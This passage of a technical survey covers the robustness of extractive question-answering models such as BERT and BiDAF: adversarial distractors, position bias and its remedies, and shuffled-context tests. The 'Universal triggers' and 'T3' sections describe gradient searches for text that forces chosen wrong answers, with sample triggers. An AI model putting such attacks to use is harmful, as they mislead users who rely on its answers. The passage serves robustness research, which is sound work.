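| Dataset | Mean context length, tokens | BERT exact match, original | BERT exact match, TASA | BERT drop | SpanBERT drop |
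|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 137 | 80.91 | 40.06 | 40.85 | 34.07 |
| Natural Questions | 153 | 67.39 | 43.23 | 24.16 | 20.66 |
| HotpotQA | 232 | 56.89 | 27.01 | 29.88 | 19.11 |
| NewsQA | 599 | 51.57 | 39.62 | 11.95 | 8.82 |
| TriviaQA | 784 | 58.61 | 51.50 | 7.11 | 3.65 |

The drops were smallest on the two datasets with long contexts, where one edited sentence and one added sentence make up a small part of the text. BiDAF lost between 5 and 28 points, and its smallest loss was also on TriviaQA.

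These drops are somewhat too large because the original scores cover every question, while the TASA scores cover only those for which the method produced an altered context (9,559 of 10,570 in SQuAD and 2,860 of 4,212 in NewsQA). If BERT kept its usual accuracy on the rest, its score over the whole set would be about 44 on SQuAD and 43 on NewsQA, and the NewsQA drop would be 8 points instead of 12.

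The two edits together lowered BERT's score on SQuAD more than either did alone. BERT scored 59.6 with only the added sentence, 54.1 with only the synonyms and 40.1 with both. When the added sentence kept the correct answer, BERT scored 57.6, at least partly because a correct answer counts whichever sentence it comes from.

Annotators judged that the given answer was still right in 79.1% of a sample of 150 TASA contexts. The synonym dictionaries probably caused some of the failures. They turned "in order to stimulate" into "in rank to stimulate", and "subscription to sports channels" into "subscription to gambols epithelial ducts". The second change, like several others in the published examples, is outside the key sentence, where the procedure as described gives no reason to replace keywords.

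### Universal triggers

AddAny and TASA run a new search for every question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, instead looked for one word sequence, a trigger, that would make a model give a chosen wrong answer to any question of a certain type. They chose the target answers before searching: "to kill american people" for "why" questions, "donald trump" for "who", "january 2014" for "when" and "new york" for "where". The search then filled in the words around the target answer, making a trigger of up to about ten words in total.

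Let $t$ be a paragraph with its question, $\tilde y$ the target answer, and $L$ a loss that is low when the reader gives high probability to the target's start and end. The best trigger $t_{adv}$ minimises the average loss over many examples:

$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(\tilde y,\,f(t_{adv};t))\big]$$

The search starts with "the" in every free position. Running the reader on every word in the vocabulary would be slow, so the search uses the gradient to estimate the effect of each replacement. If the current word has vector $e$ and a candidate has vector $e'$, the estimated change in loss is

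$$(e'-e)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e}L$$

For example, if the vectors differ by $(0.5,-1)$ and the gradient is $(-2,1)$, the estimate is $-2$, so the candidate looks promising. The search runs the reader on the 20 best candidates for each position, keeps the five best sequences, and moves to the next position.

Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers using 2,000 examples held out from the SQuAD training data and tested them on the development set. They counted a success only when the reader returned exactly the target answer. They also ran the search against two copies of BiDAF trained from different random starting points, and used the resulting triggers to test word order and placement.

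| Success on BiDAF, 2019 (%) | Why | Who | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target answer alone, at the front | 0.6 | 13.8 | 28.6 | 16.9 |
| Trigger found against one BiDAF | 31.6 | 48.3 | 44.0 | 46.7 |
| Trigger found against two BiDAFs | 31.6 | 34.4 | 39.4 | 42.9 |
| The same, shuffled, average of ten | 1.7 | 27.8 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| The same, shuffled, best of ten | 6.5 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 40.8 |
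| The same, at the end of the paragraph | 37.4 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 31.6 |

Each shuffle rearranged the words around the target and left the target intact. The best shuffle was nearly as effective as the original trigger for every question type except "why". The "why" trigger, "why how; known because: to kill american people", has all its extra words before the target, and an average shuffle nearly eliminated its effect. The "where" trigger repeats "where" on both sides of "new york", so rearranging it changes less.

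Moving the triggers to the end of the paragraph weakened three of them, but this is poor evidence of position bias because the search had optimised them for the front. The "why" trigger improved from 31.6% to 37.4%, a difference of only nine of the 155 "why" questions in the development set.

The surrounding words mattered more than the particular target. The "who" trigger still succeeded 40.8% of the time when "jeff dean" replaced "donald trump", and the "where" trigger's success rate rose to 49.2% with "los angeles" as the target. Wallace and colleagues also looked for words that occur unusually often within four words of the answers to each question type. "Because" ranked highest among words before "why" answers. But triggers built from these words did little better than the target alone, and the best of 20 "why" triggers never succeeded, so simple word associations can't explain the whole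 effect.

### T3

*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2020) uses gradients to search for a whole distractor sentence. It first turns the question into a statement with a false answer. For example, "Who ended the series in 1989?" becomes "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989". This statement would contradict the paragraph, so the search has to change it.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a vector and reconstructs the input from that vector. Wang and colleagues built one that combines word vectors up a sentence's grammatical tree until a single vector at the root represents the whole sentence. The decoder goes back down the same tree and produces a word at each node. Because vectors can change by tiny amounts, the search for distractor text can follow gradients, and the tree keeps the decoded words in roughly grammatical positions.

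Let $z$ be the sentence's vector and $z^{*}$ the change to it. The search minimises

$$\lVert z^{*}\rVert+c\sum_{j=1}^{2}\max\big(\ell_j-Z_j(t_j),\,-\kappa\big)$$

Here $Z_1(t_1)$ and $Z_2(t_2)$ are the reader's start and end scores at the target positions, and $\ell_j$ is the highest score at any other position. If the target start scores 5 and the highest other start scores 8, the start term is 3. The term falls as this gap narrows, and stops falling once the target's score is higher by $\kappa$. The first part of the formula favours small changes, and $c$ sets the balance between that part and the score terms. In the example, the resulting text was "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", and the reader output "Donald Trump".

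T3(Sent) changes only the root vector, while T3(Word) changes the vector of every word, has more freedom and is more effective. In one version, the search targets a position and can also rewrite the false answer. This lowered BERT's F1 from 88.6 to 33.2 and BiDAF's from 70.6 to 17.6. With a fixed false answer, T3(Word) made BERT return exactly that answer for 43.4% of questions and T3(Sent) for 32.1%, compared with 1.4% for universal triggers, which Wang and colleagues ran as a baseline. The attack was much weaker when an ordinary word-by-word autoencoder replaced the tree-based one, leaving BiDAF with an F1 of 57.5.

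To test placement, Wang and colleagues found sentences against one BERT and inserted them into contexts for another BERT with different parameters.

| F1 of the second BERT | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3(Word) | 36.3 | 43.4 | 36.4 |
| T3(Sent) | 47.0 | 56.7 | 52.0 |

T3(Sent) distractors clearly did the most damage at the front of the paragraph, and T3(Word) distractors did about as much damage there as at the end, even though the search had optimised both for the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that BERT pays more attention to both ends of a paragraph than to its middle, although this experiment measured only scores.

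### Access, fluency, validity and transfer

| Method | Access needed for the search | Fluency | Evidence of validity | Transfer to other readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddAny | Answer probabilities, for each question | Gibberish | No contradictions in 100 failures; no test on people | Weak |
| TASA | Answer probabilities, for each question | Sentences with odd word choices | Answer still right in 79.1% of contexts | Not measured; a new search for each reader |
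| Universal triggers | Gradients, once per question type | Gibberish | No test on people | Uneven |
| T3 | Gradients, for each question | Broken but sentence-like | Answer still right in 85.9% of contexts | Good within a design, weaker across designs |

Finding a universal trigger requires the most access to a model, but using one requires none, because anyone can paste a finished trigger into a paragraph. Universal triggers transfer to other readers less well than it first appears. The "when" trigger succeeded 20.8% of the time on QANet, the 2018 reader by Yu and colleagues, but "january 2014" alone succeeded 19.2% of the time. The "why" trigger transferred best, succeeding on 49.7% of questions for a BiDAF reader with ELMo embeddings, and on 72.9% after Wallace and colleagues removed words from it while querying that reader. The natural-sounding triggers in *Universal Adversarial Attacks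 with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) also transferred unevenly. They were found by searching against a recurrent sentiment classifier, and they lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by between 14% and 51%.

T3's results also depend heavily on whether the attacker has the reader or a close copy of it. Text found against one BERT lowered another BERT to 36.4 F1, almost as far as the first. Text found against BiDAF lowered BERT only to 57.6, whereas AddSent, which needs no gradients, lowered it to 52.6. When Cao and colleagues ran T3 in its black-box setting, BERT's exact match on SQuAD fell only to 71.6.

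T3 has an advantage in validity because it leaves the original context unchanged, but the annotators who rated TASA still rejected the answer in 14.1% of T3's contexts. Some of T3's sentences may contradict the paragraph, and some of the rejections are probably annotator mistakes. The annotators rejected the answer in 20.9% of TASA's contexts, but without ratings of unaltered contexts, it is hard to say how many of those rejections come from TASA's synonyms. The fluency ranking was clearer, with TASA averaging 1.83 and T3 averaging 2.64 on a scale from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

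Wang and colleagues also had people answer questions on T3's contexts. Human F1 fell from 91.0 to 81.8 with T3(Sent) and 82.9 with T3(Word), but random tie-breaking between annotators caused part of this drop. Resolving every tie in favour of the answer closest to the correct one raised the T3(Word) score to 89.2. This correction is generous, so the true effect is somewhere between 2 and 8 points. To prevent contradictions, T3 requires the new sentence to share no words with the key sentence. The published examples don't always follow this rule. For instance, "Majority rule reconstructed but our citizens" repeats two words from the sentence that explains the majority rule.

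Universal triggers are the easiest for people to spot, as *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) points out, but readable ones may also affect people's judgement. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, searched for fluent triggers against a sentiment classifier and found the phrase "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Triggers of this kind made the classifier label most positive film reviews negative, but a person might also hesitate over a review that opens with those words. Similarly, a fluent trigger for question answering that gives a reason could be a real answer to a "why" question.

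### Does gibberish test reading?

A score of 6.7 under AddAny shows that, for most questions, a search with thousands of queries can find a string that damages the model's answer. The score is not a measure of how well the model understands ordinary paragraphs, since a model could handle almost every natural text correctly and still be vulnerable to such strings.

A model misled by AddSent may have used the meaning of the text but confused two similar statements. That explanation does not apply to gibberish, because a random-looking string states nothing. The sentence with the correct answer is still in the paragraph, so a model that chose answers because the text supported them should not take one from the string.

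Results that don't depend on one model's parameters are more informative. About a third of the damage from AddAny remained when its distractors were tested on a different model, and the "where" trigger worked on more than a third of questions even with its words in random order. These effects suggest patterns that hold across many questions or models, such as choosing a place name because it is next to the word "where".

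Wallace and colleagues tested this by cutting each question down to its question word. BiDAF then returned the trigger's target answer for every "who", "when" and "where" question and for 96% of "why" questions. They took this as evidence that models rely heavily on matching the type of answer. But a person asked only "who?" could not find the intended answer either. With the full question, the triggers failed more than half the time, so the rest of the question helped BiDAF resist them.

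A model that checks more of the question should be less affected by gibberish, and *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (Chen and Durrett, 2020) provides some evidence for this. Its model breaks the question into verbs and their attached phrases, then searches connected parts of the context for a counterpart to each. The 2019 triggers lowered its F1 by 2.0 to 5.6 points, depending on the question type, compared with 8.3 to 16.8 points for an ordinary BERT.

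## Reliance on the position of the answer

Most successful distractors work because they resemble the question. A model can also rely on where answers usually appeared in its training data, which is called position bias. This bias can involve absolute or relative position. Absolute position is the answer's place in the context, such as the first sentence. Relative position is the answer's direction and distance from the nearest word that the context shares with the question. A model can have one bias without the other, since an answer in the last sentence may still directly follow a shared word.

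An ordinary test set can hide a model's bias toward certain answer positions. If the test answers appear in the same positions as the training answers, the bias raises the model's score. Researchers have therefore deliberately skewed the answer positions in training sets and tested models on answers in other positions.

### Training on answers from one sentence

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, selected the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answers lie in the first sentence of the paragraph. They trained BiDAF, BERT-base and XLNet-base on these questions, using the full paragraphs, and tested them on the whole development set. For comparison, they trained the same models on a random sample of equal size.

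| Training set (F1 on the full development set, 2020) | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD | 76.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Random sample | 70.5 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| First-sentence answers | 27.9 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| The same, later sentences deleted | 63.2 | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| The same, sentences shuffled | 65.2 | 81.9 | 86.2 |

The skewed BERT scored 85.8 on development questions with answers in the first sentence but only 12.1 on the rest. BiDAF scored 72.9 and 4.3, respectively. For XLNet, the paper reports 87.2 and 16.8. Those scores would average 41.0 over the development set, not the 45.3 the paper gives, so at least one of its figures must be wrong.

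The last two rows of the table are controls that keep the same questions and answers. Deleting the later sentences from the training paragraphs, or shuffling the sentences so that answers appeared throughout the paragraphs, restored most of the lost score. The failure therefore came from the arrangement of the text, not from anything specific to questions about opening sentences.

Deleting the sentences after the first probably helped because of the softmax, even though every answer was still at the beginning. When the model trains on a full paragraph, each step raises the score of the correct position and lowers the scores of all the others. Positions after the first sentence are never correct in the skewed set, so the model learns to score them low whatever they contain. In a shortened paragraph those positions don't exist, so the model never learns to score them low.

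Skewing the answers towards other sentences harmed BERT less. It scored 43.1 when trained on answers in the second sentence, 52.9 for the third, 58.0 for the fourth and 66.7 for the fifth or later. The fourth-sentence set had half as many examples as the second-sentence set, so more data can't explain the rise. Ko and colleagues point out that the boundaries of later sentences vary more between paragraphs, which makes the positional pattern less precise. BiDAF stayed between 16 and 26 on all four sets.

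The effect also appeared outside Wikipedia paragraphs. On NewsQA, BERT scored 28.0 after training on 17,000 examples with answers in the first sentence, 56.2 after training on as many with later answers, and 69.9 after training on the full set. On Natural Questions, with 40,000 examples in each skewed set, training on later answers lowered the score more than training on first-sentence answers did, to 49.6 rather than 56.8, compared with 78.8 for the full set.

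### What changes inside BERT

To trace the bias through BERT's layers, Ko and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each word's input embedding and the vector at the same position in each layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and they used it to measure how much information about the word survives.

In the last layer of the skewed model, similarity was high for the first few words of the paragraph and then dropped. BERT trained on all of SQuAD had lower similarity at the start of the paragraph. The researchers also computed the rank correlation between these similarities and the final start scores, which measures how closely the two agree on the order of the words. This correlation was much higher in the skewed model, especially in the last few layers. They concluded that the skewed model's predictions depend heavily on the first few words.

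This evidence is only a correlation, and a vector can carry information about a word without pointing in the same direction as the word's embedding. Their first remedy, entropy regularisation, is a more direct test. Let $s_i$ be the similarity at position $i$ in the last layer, divided by the sum over all positions. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{start}}+L_{\text{end}}-\lambda H,\qquad H=-\sum_i s_i\log s_i$$

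where the first two terms are the usual losses and $\lambda$ is 5. The entropy $H$ is highest when all the similarities are equal. With two words, shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. The extra term thus rewards the model for preserving words equally well everywhere.

The term raised BERT's F1 on answers in later sentences only from 12.1 to 15.7. Either it failed to even out the similarities, or the uneven similarities are more a result of the bias than its cause.

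Changing how the model represents position helped somewhat more. For each input, Ko and colleagues drew 384 of BERT's 512 position numbers at random and assigned them in ascending order, so the words kept their order but not their exact positions. This raised F1 on later answers to 34.6. XLNet, which encodes the distances between words instead of their absolute positions, still lost 43 points compared with its own random sample. Distance-based encodings don't guarantee robustness on other tasks either. *Impact of Position Bias on Language Models in Token Classification* (2023) reports that BERT variants with such encodings lost about 5% in F1 at finding names when the names appeared later in longer sequences.

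### Training alongside a bias model

The remedy that worked best comes from Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They first build a bias model, which can use only the shortcut. While the main model trains, they combine its probabilities $p_i$ with the bias model's probabilities $b_i$ and compute the loss from the result:

$$\hat p_i=\text{softmax}\big(\log p_i+\log b_i\big)$$

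Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. Training changes only the main model, which is used alone at test time. Clark and colleagues call this method Bias Product.

For position bias, the bias model can be a table of how often training answers lie in each sentence. Suppose a context has three sentences, each with one candidate answer, and 80% of training answers lie in the first sentence, 10% in the second and 10% in the third. An untrained reader gives each candidate a probability of 1/3.

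A training step raises the correct candidate's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers each wrong candidate's score in proportion to its own probability. If the answer to a training question is in the first sentence and the reader rates three candidates as equally likely, the adjustments in ordinary training are +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. With the prior added, the combined probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the adjustments shrink to +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. Because the prior already accounts for most of the answer, the step does little to teach the reader to choose the first sentence.

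If the answer is in the third sentence, the training signal that raises the correct candidate's score grows from 0.67 to 0.9, so questions that contradict the positional pattern have more influence on training.

Suppose that, after training, the answer to a new question is in the third sentence and the wording favours the three candidates in the ratio 1 : 1 : 4. A reader that has learned the positional prior multiplies this ratio by 0.8 : 0.1 : 0.1, which gives the first candidate a probability of 62% and the correct one 31%. If the bias model captured the prior during training instead, the reader uses only the wording and gives the correct candidate 67%.

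The multiplication is justified if, once the answer is known, the shortcut and the rest of the example carry independent information. Clark and colleagues tested a three-way classification task that violates this condition. They inserted a marker that usually revealed the label and a second signal that showed when the marker was unreliable. Their main model learned to cancel out the bias model in the unreliable cases. When they randomised the markers, the main model gave the marked label an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model.

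Their improved method, Learned-Mixin, lets the model decide how much weight to give the bias model for each example $x$:

$$\hat p_i=\text{softmax}\big(\log p_i+g(x)\log b_i\big),\qquad g(x)\ge 0$$

In the classification task, $g$ was about 0 when the marker was unreliable and 1.91 otherwise. The marked label's average probability was 34.5%. Ensembling with a different bias model, which picks a sentence by its word overlap with the question, also raised a modified BiDAF's score by 9 points on SQuAD with added distractors.

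Ko and colleagues used both methods on their skewed training set. They tried one prior over sentences and another over individual word positions.

| BERT trained on first-sentence answers, F1 (2020) | First-sentence answers | Later answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 |
| Entropy regularisation | 86.2 | 15.7 | 40.0 |
| Random position numbers | 80.7 | 34.6 | 50.5 |
| Word prior, Learned-Mixin | 86.6 | 13.4 | 38.6 |
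| Sentence prior, Bias Product | 87.1 | 18.7 | 42.2 |
| Sentence prior, Learned-Mixin | 85.2 | 79.8 | 81.6 |

The best method raised BERT's exact match on the full development set from 31.20 to 73.33, and its F1 from 37.48 to 81.64, which is within 4 points of the F1 for the random sample. It also raised BiDAF to 62.8 and XLNet to 79.2, but lowered their scores on first-sentence answers by 6 and 5 points, respectively.

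The large difference between the two sentence-prior rows may come from how the printed equations define $\log b_i$. Ko and colleagues set it equal to the frequency itself instead of the frequency's logarithm. For the skewed set, this makes $\log b_i$ equal to 1 in the first sentence and 0 elsewhere, so Bias Product multiplies first-sentence probabilities by only $e\approx 2.7$. In Learned-Mixin, the learned weight $g$ averaged 7.42 for BERT, which raises the factor to $e^{7.42}\approx 1{,}670$. If their code follows the equations, Bias Product hardly corrected for the skew, and $g$ made up for the small factor in Learned-Mixin.

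A factor of 1,670 practically removes the later sentences from the competition during training. That would explain why the result, 81.6, is so close to the 81.2 that BERT reached when Ko and colleagues deleted those sentences. Ensembling has an advantage over deletion, because the model receives the whole paragraph and can learn to combine information from several sentences.

Learned-Mixin also worked for other skews, though less completely. It raised BERT's score from 43.1 to 80.4 when the model was trained on examples with answers in the second sentence, but only from 66.7 to 72.3 when the answers were in the fifth sentence or later. On NewsQA, with training answers in the first sentence, it raised F1 from 28.0 to 44.5, still far below the 69.9 achieved by training on the full set.

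### Reading one sentence at a time

Tran and Kretchmar (2023), in *Single-Sentence Reader*, removed the positional clue by giving the reader each sentence separately. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Rewrite each sentence with a separate language model so that it makes sense alone. "The game was played on February 7, 2016", for example, becomes a sentence about Super Bowl 50.
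3. Let the reader answer the question from each sentence.
4. Return the non-empty answer with the highest probability.

Tran and Kretchmar trained the reader only on questions answered in a paragraph's first sentence, with the rest of the paragraph removed. This alone was not enough because a softmax within one sentence doesn't show whether that sentence contains an answer, a problem Clark and Gardner had found with separate paragraphs. Tran and Kretchmar therefore added unanswerable examples, each pairing a question with a similarly worded opening sentence from another paragraph, and trained the reader to return nothing for them.

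| Average of six BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT readers, F1 (2023) | First-sentence answers | Later answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed training, whole paragraphs | 91.1 | 22.9 |
| Single sentences, no unanswerable examples | 65.2 | 50.8 |
| Single sentences with unanswerable examples | 81.2 | 73.4 |
| The same, forced to answer | 85.4 | 76.8 |
| Random sample of equal size, whole paragraphs | 90.3 | 89.8 |

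The forced version keeps the two best predictions from each sentence, so at least one is a real span and the reader can no longer abstain. Tran and Kretchmar say their readers nearly match ordinarily trained ones, but even the forced version scores 13 points lower on answers that appear later.

In Ko and colleagues' deletion control, BERT trained on almost the same shortened contexts but was tested on complete paragraphs, and it scored 81.2 overall. Tran and Kretchmar's forced BERT-base averaged about 75 over the whole development set. The training settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the benefit came from shortening the training contexts and that reading sentences separately at test time reduced it.

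The rewriting causes some of that loss. One paragraph states that the Broncos beat the Patriots and that "They joined the Patriots, Dallas Cowboys, and Pittsburgh Steelers" with eight Super Bowl appearances. The rewriting model replaced "They" with "The Carolina Panthers", which made the sentence useless for a question about the Broncos. The procedure is also slow because it rewrites every sentence and runs the reader on each one separately.

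### Distance from the question's words

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, studied relative position. Let the answer run from word $s$ to word $e$, and let a word at position $j$ of the context also occur in the question. Its position relative to the answer is

$$f(j)=\begin{cases}j-s & j<s\\ 0 & s\le j\le e\\ j-e & j>e\end{cases}$$

Each word shared by the question and the context has a position relative to the answer, and the relative position $d$ is the one closest to zero. One SQuAD question, about when Notre Dame first granted doctorates, includes the phrase "in what year", and the context reads "This changed in 1924 with formal requirements". The shared word "in" comes directly before the answer, "1924", so $d=-1$. When $d$ is negative, a reader could find the answer by looking to the right of a shared word.

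In about six out of ten SQuAD training examples, the answer contains or is right next to a word that also appears in the question. This is partly inevitable, because common words like "in" and "the" are counted.

Shinoda and colleagues built four skewed training sets: $d\le-1$ (33,256 examples), $|d|=1$ (30,003), $d=0$ (21,266) and $d\ge1$ (25,191). They trained BERT-base on each. The table covers three of the four sets, and bold type marks positions that occurred in training.

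| Training set (F1 by $d$, 2022) | ≤ −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD | **82.2** | **90.8** | **90.3** | **86.5** | **92.5** | **90.1** | **81.4** |
| $d\le-1$ | **78.2** | **88.3** | **88.4** | 67.8 | 71.6 | 77.2 | 69.5 |
| The same, corrected | **77.0** | **86.7** | **86.3** | 74.3 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 75.9 |
| $d=0$ | 60.8 | 67.9 | 73.1 | **82.9** | 67.7 | 64.7 | 52.9 |
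| The same, corrected | 65.1 | 70.5 | 72.5 | **81.3** | 68.3 | 68.5 | 59.5 |
| $d\ge1$ | 68.0 | 74.6 | 74.1 | 63.2 | **90.3** | **89.4** | **75.4** |
| The same, corrected | 71.2 | 80.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | **87.5** | **84.3** | **74.2** |

BERT lost between 12 and 29 points on positions missing from training, compared with training on all of SQuAD. The smaller amount of data explains only a little of this, since BERT lost less than 4 points when trained on Ko and colleagues' random sample of similar size. The losses are much smaller than the 70-odd-point gap between first-sentence and later answers for the BERT trained on skewed data. They may also reflect factors other than position, such as answer length. Longer answers are more likely to contain a word from the question, so a model trained only on $d=0$ may have learned to predict long answers.

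The correction is Learned-Mixin with a new bias model called PosOnly, a reader whose input is the context as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for each word that also occurs in the question. PosOnly can learn any pattern in the relative positions without having the pattern specified in advance. The correction improved F1 by up to 11 points on positions missing from training, with one slight loss, and lowered it by 1 to 5 points on positions seen in training.

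Shinoda and colleagues also tried a fixed rule, AnsPrior, as the bias model. Its printed formula seems to have left and right reversed, because it favours positions to the left of a shared word when the answers are to the right. The experiment may have contained the same mistake. When they combined AnsPrior with Bias Product on the $d\le-1$ set, F1 at $d=1$ fell from 71.6 to 25.2, as one would expect if training had to lower the model's scores for the positions that the rule wrongly favoured.

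### Newer encoders

Recent work on encoders and position deals mostly with retrieval, where a model ranks paragraphs by how well they fit a question. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) grouped SQuAD questions by where in the paragraph the answer begins. Embedding models, which turn the question and the paragraph into separate vectors, tended to do worse when the answer came late. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 85.2 out of 100 when the answer began in the first 100 characters, and 71.1 when it began after the first 500. The reranker bge-reranker-v2-m3, which processes the question and paragraph together, scored 93.5 and 94.5 on the same two groups.

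Span-extraction readers also process the question and the passage together, so the reranker is the closer comparison. But Ko and colleagues' results show that joint processing does not protect against a skewed training set.

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, repeated the skewing experiment with eight pretrained models, including BERT and its successor ModernBERT. They fine-tuned each as a retriever on roughly 41,000 synthetic questions about the beginning, middle or end of Wikipedia articles, or on an even mixture of all three. All eight favoured the part of the text that their training questions targeted. After training on beginnings, ModernBERT-large scored 35% lower at its worst answer position in SQuAD than at its best. After training on the even mixture, the difference was 8%.

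On three standard retrieval benchmarks, however, the models trained on beginnings outscored those trained on the mixture, with an average of 0.393 against 0.345. In two of these benchmarks, most of the relevant evidence appears early in the text, so the bias toward beginnings raised scores.

In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (2026) tested a multiple-choice model, also built on ModernBERT, on long synthetic documents. Accuracy was 60% when the relevant passage came first and 38% when 100 tokens of office boilerplate preceded it. Compared with fine-tuning on short texts, fine-tuning on documents with the passage at random places in similar boilerplate raised accuracy by 27.6 points for passages within the model's window. The gain fell to 13.2 points when the surrounding text came from an encyclopedia and disappeared when it came from the model's other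 tasks. The model had apparently learned both to use text further into the document and to ignore a certain kind of filler.

### How skewed is ordinary SQuAD?

Ordinary training sets include answers from later sentences, but SQuAD's answers are still concentrated near the start of the paragraph. Ko and colleagues counted 32% of its training answers in the first sentence, 24% in the second, 18% in the third, 12% in the fourth and 14% further on. Some of this skew is unavoidable, because many paragraphs have fewer than five sentences.

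A model that always answered from the first sentence would get two thirds of the SQuAD training questions wrong, so ordinary training discourages this shortcut. BERT trained on all of SQuAD scored 88.7 on questions answered in the first sentence and 88.6 on those answered later. Bias ensembling changed these scores by at most 0.3 points, as expected if there was little position bias to remove.

In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT-base on sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions, gradually varying the share of answers outside the first sentence. Scores on questions answered inside and outside the first sentence became equal when that share was about 70%, close to the 68% in ordinary SQuAD.

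Another experiment compared position with two other shortcuts: choosing the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, and choosing the only name of the right type. Models were trained on questions that all three shortcuts could solve, then tested on questions that only one could solve. They scored highest where only position worked, and did so within the first few hundred training steps. Position was therefore the easiest shortcut to learn, but it was also the easiest to prevent, since almost no mixture of examples closed the gap for word matching or type matching.

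In ordinary SQuAD training data, relying on a fixed answer position often fails, but choosing the sentence worded most like the question fails much less often, which helps to explain the distractor results. Jia and Liang put their distractors at the end of the paragraph, where answers are comparatively rare. A preference for early answers would have protected models from these distractors, so it can't be why they worked. It might still add to the effect of a distractor at the front.

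The case is less clear for relative position. Even after training on all of SQuAD, BERT scored about 8 points lower when the nearest shared word was three or more words from the answer than when it was one or two words away. Position bias could cause this, but such questions may also be harder because their wording differs more from the text. The PosOnly correction left these scores almost unchanged, at 82.5 and 81.2, which suggests either that the questions are harder or that the correction doesn't work on ordinary data. The correction raised F1 from 67.1 to 80.4 on questions that share no words with the context, but there are only 15 of those, so two more correct answers would account for the whole gain.

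The risk of relying on absolute position is greatest when a model is fine-tuned on a specialised collection whose answers are nearly always in the same place, and then tested on similar data. Adversarial training can create a similar pattern if its distractors are always in the same place. Even on ordinary SQuAD, the near-equal scores for first-sentence and later answers come from different questions, so they don't show whether a model keeps its answer to the same question when the key sentence moves. Shuffled contexts test this directly.

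## Reordered, split and merged sentences

Shuffling all the sentences in the context is a simple way to move the key sentence. The facts stay in the text, but the answer usually moves and most sentences get new neighbours. A model that relies on the answer's position or surroundings should therefore score lower.

### Shuffled contexts

Sen and Saffari fine-tuned BERT-base separately on five datasets: SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, NewsQA and QuAC. They kept the training contexts in their ordinary order, then randomly shuffled the sentences in each test context. QuAC contains questions that one crowdworker asked another about a Wikipedia article.

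| Dataset (BERT-base, 2020) | Mean context length, words | Original F1 | Shuffled F1 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 120 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 93% |
| TriviaQA | 746 | 58.7 | 38.7 | 66% |
| Natural Questions | 96 | 73.5 | 64.5 | 88% |
| QuAC | 395 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 97% |
| NewsQA | 709 | 60.1 | 48.2 | 80% |

Performance fell most on TriviaQA and NewsQA, the two datasets with the longest contexts. One reason may be the size of BERT's window. These models processed up to 384 tokens at a time, including the question, and split longer texts into overlapping windows that started 128 tokens apart. An average SQuAD context fits in one window, so the model processes all the sentences together whatever their order, while an average TriviaQA context needs at least four windows.

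Before the shuffle, two neighbouring sentences nearly always share a window. Afterwards they may be too far apart. If two sentences land at random places in a text of $L$ words, the chance that more than $w$ words separate them is roughly

$$\left(1-\frac{w}{L}\right)^2$$

For TriviaQA, $L$ is 746. Even if every word is a single token, a window has room for about 366 words of context after the question. The formula then gives 0.26, so in at least a quarter of cases the two sentences don't fit in the same BERT window.

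Context length can't be the whole explanation, though. Scores fell by 9 points on Natural Questions, which has the shortest contexts, but by less than 1 on QuAC, where contexts are fairly long. The QuAC model's score had little room to fall, because much of its original 33.3 probably came from abstaining on unanswerable questions. It still scored 20.2 when Sen and Saffari deleted every word of the question.

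Sen and Saffari interpreted their results as evidence that the models did not rely on position. That is reasonable for SQuAD, but the TriviaQA model's score fell by a third, and position bias could explain some of the drop.

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of test with BERT-large in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* and averaged the results of five shuffles. They used SQuAD, HotpotQA, CoQA (conversations about a passage) and DuoRC (questions about films).

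| Dataset (BERT-large, 2019) | Mean sentences per context | Original F1 | Shuffled F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 5.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 6.1 | 81.9 | 80.7 | 1.2 |
| DuoRC | 25.3 | 58.4 | 56.1 | 2.3 |
| CoQA | 18.8 | 77.4 | 72.2 | 5.2 |
| HotpotQA | 47.8 | 63.6 | 53.7 | 9.9 |

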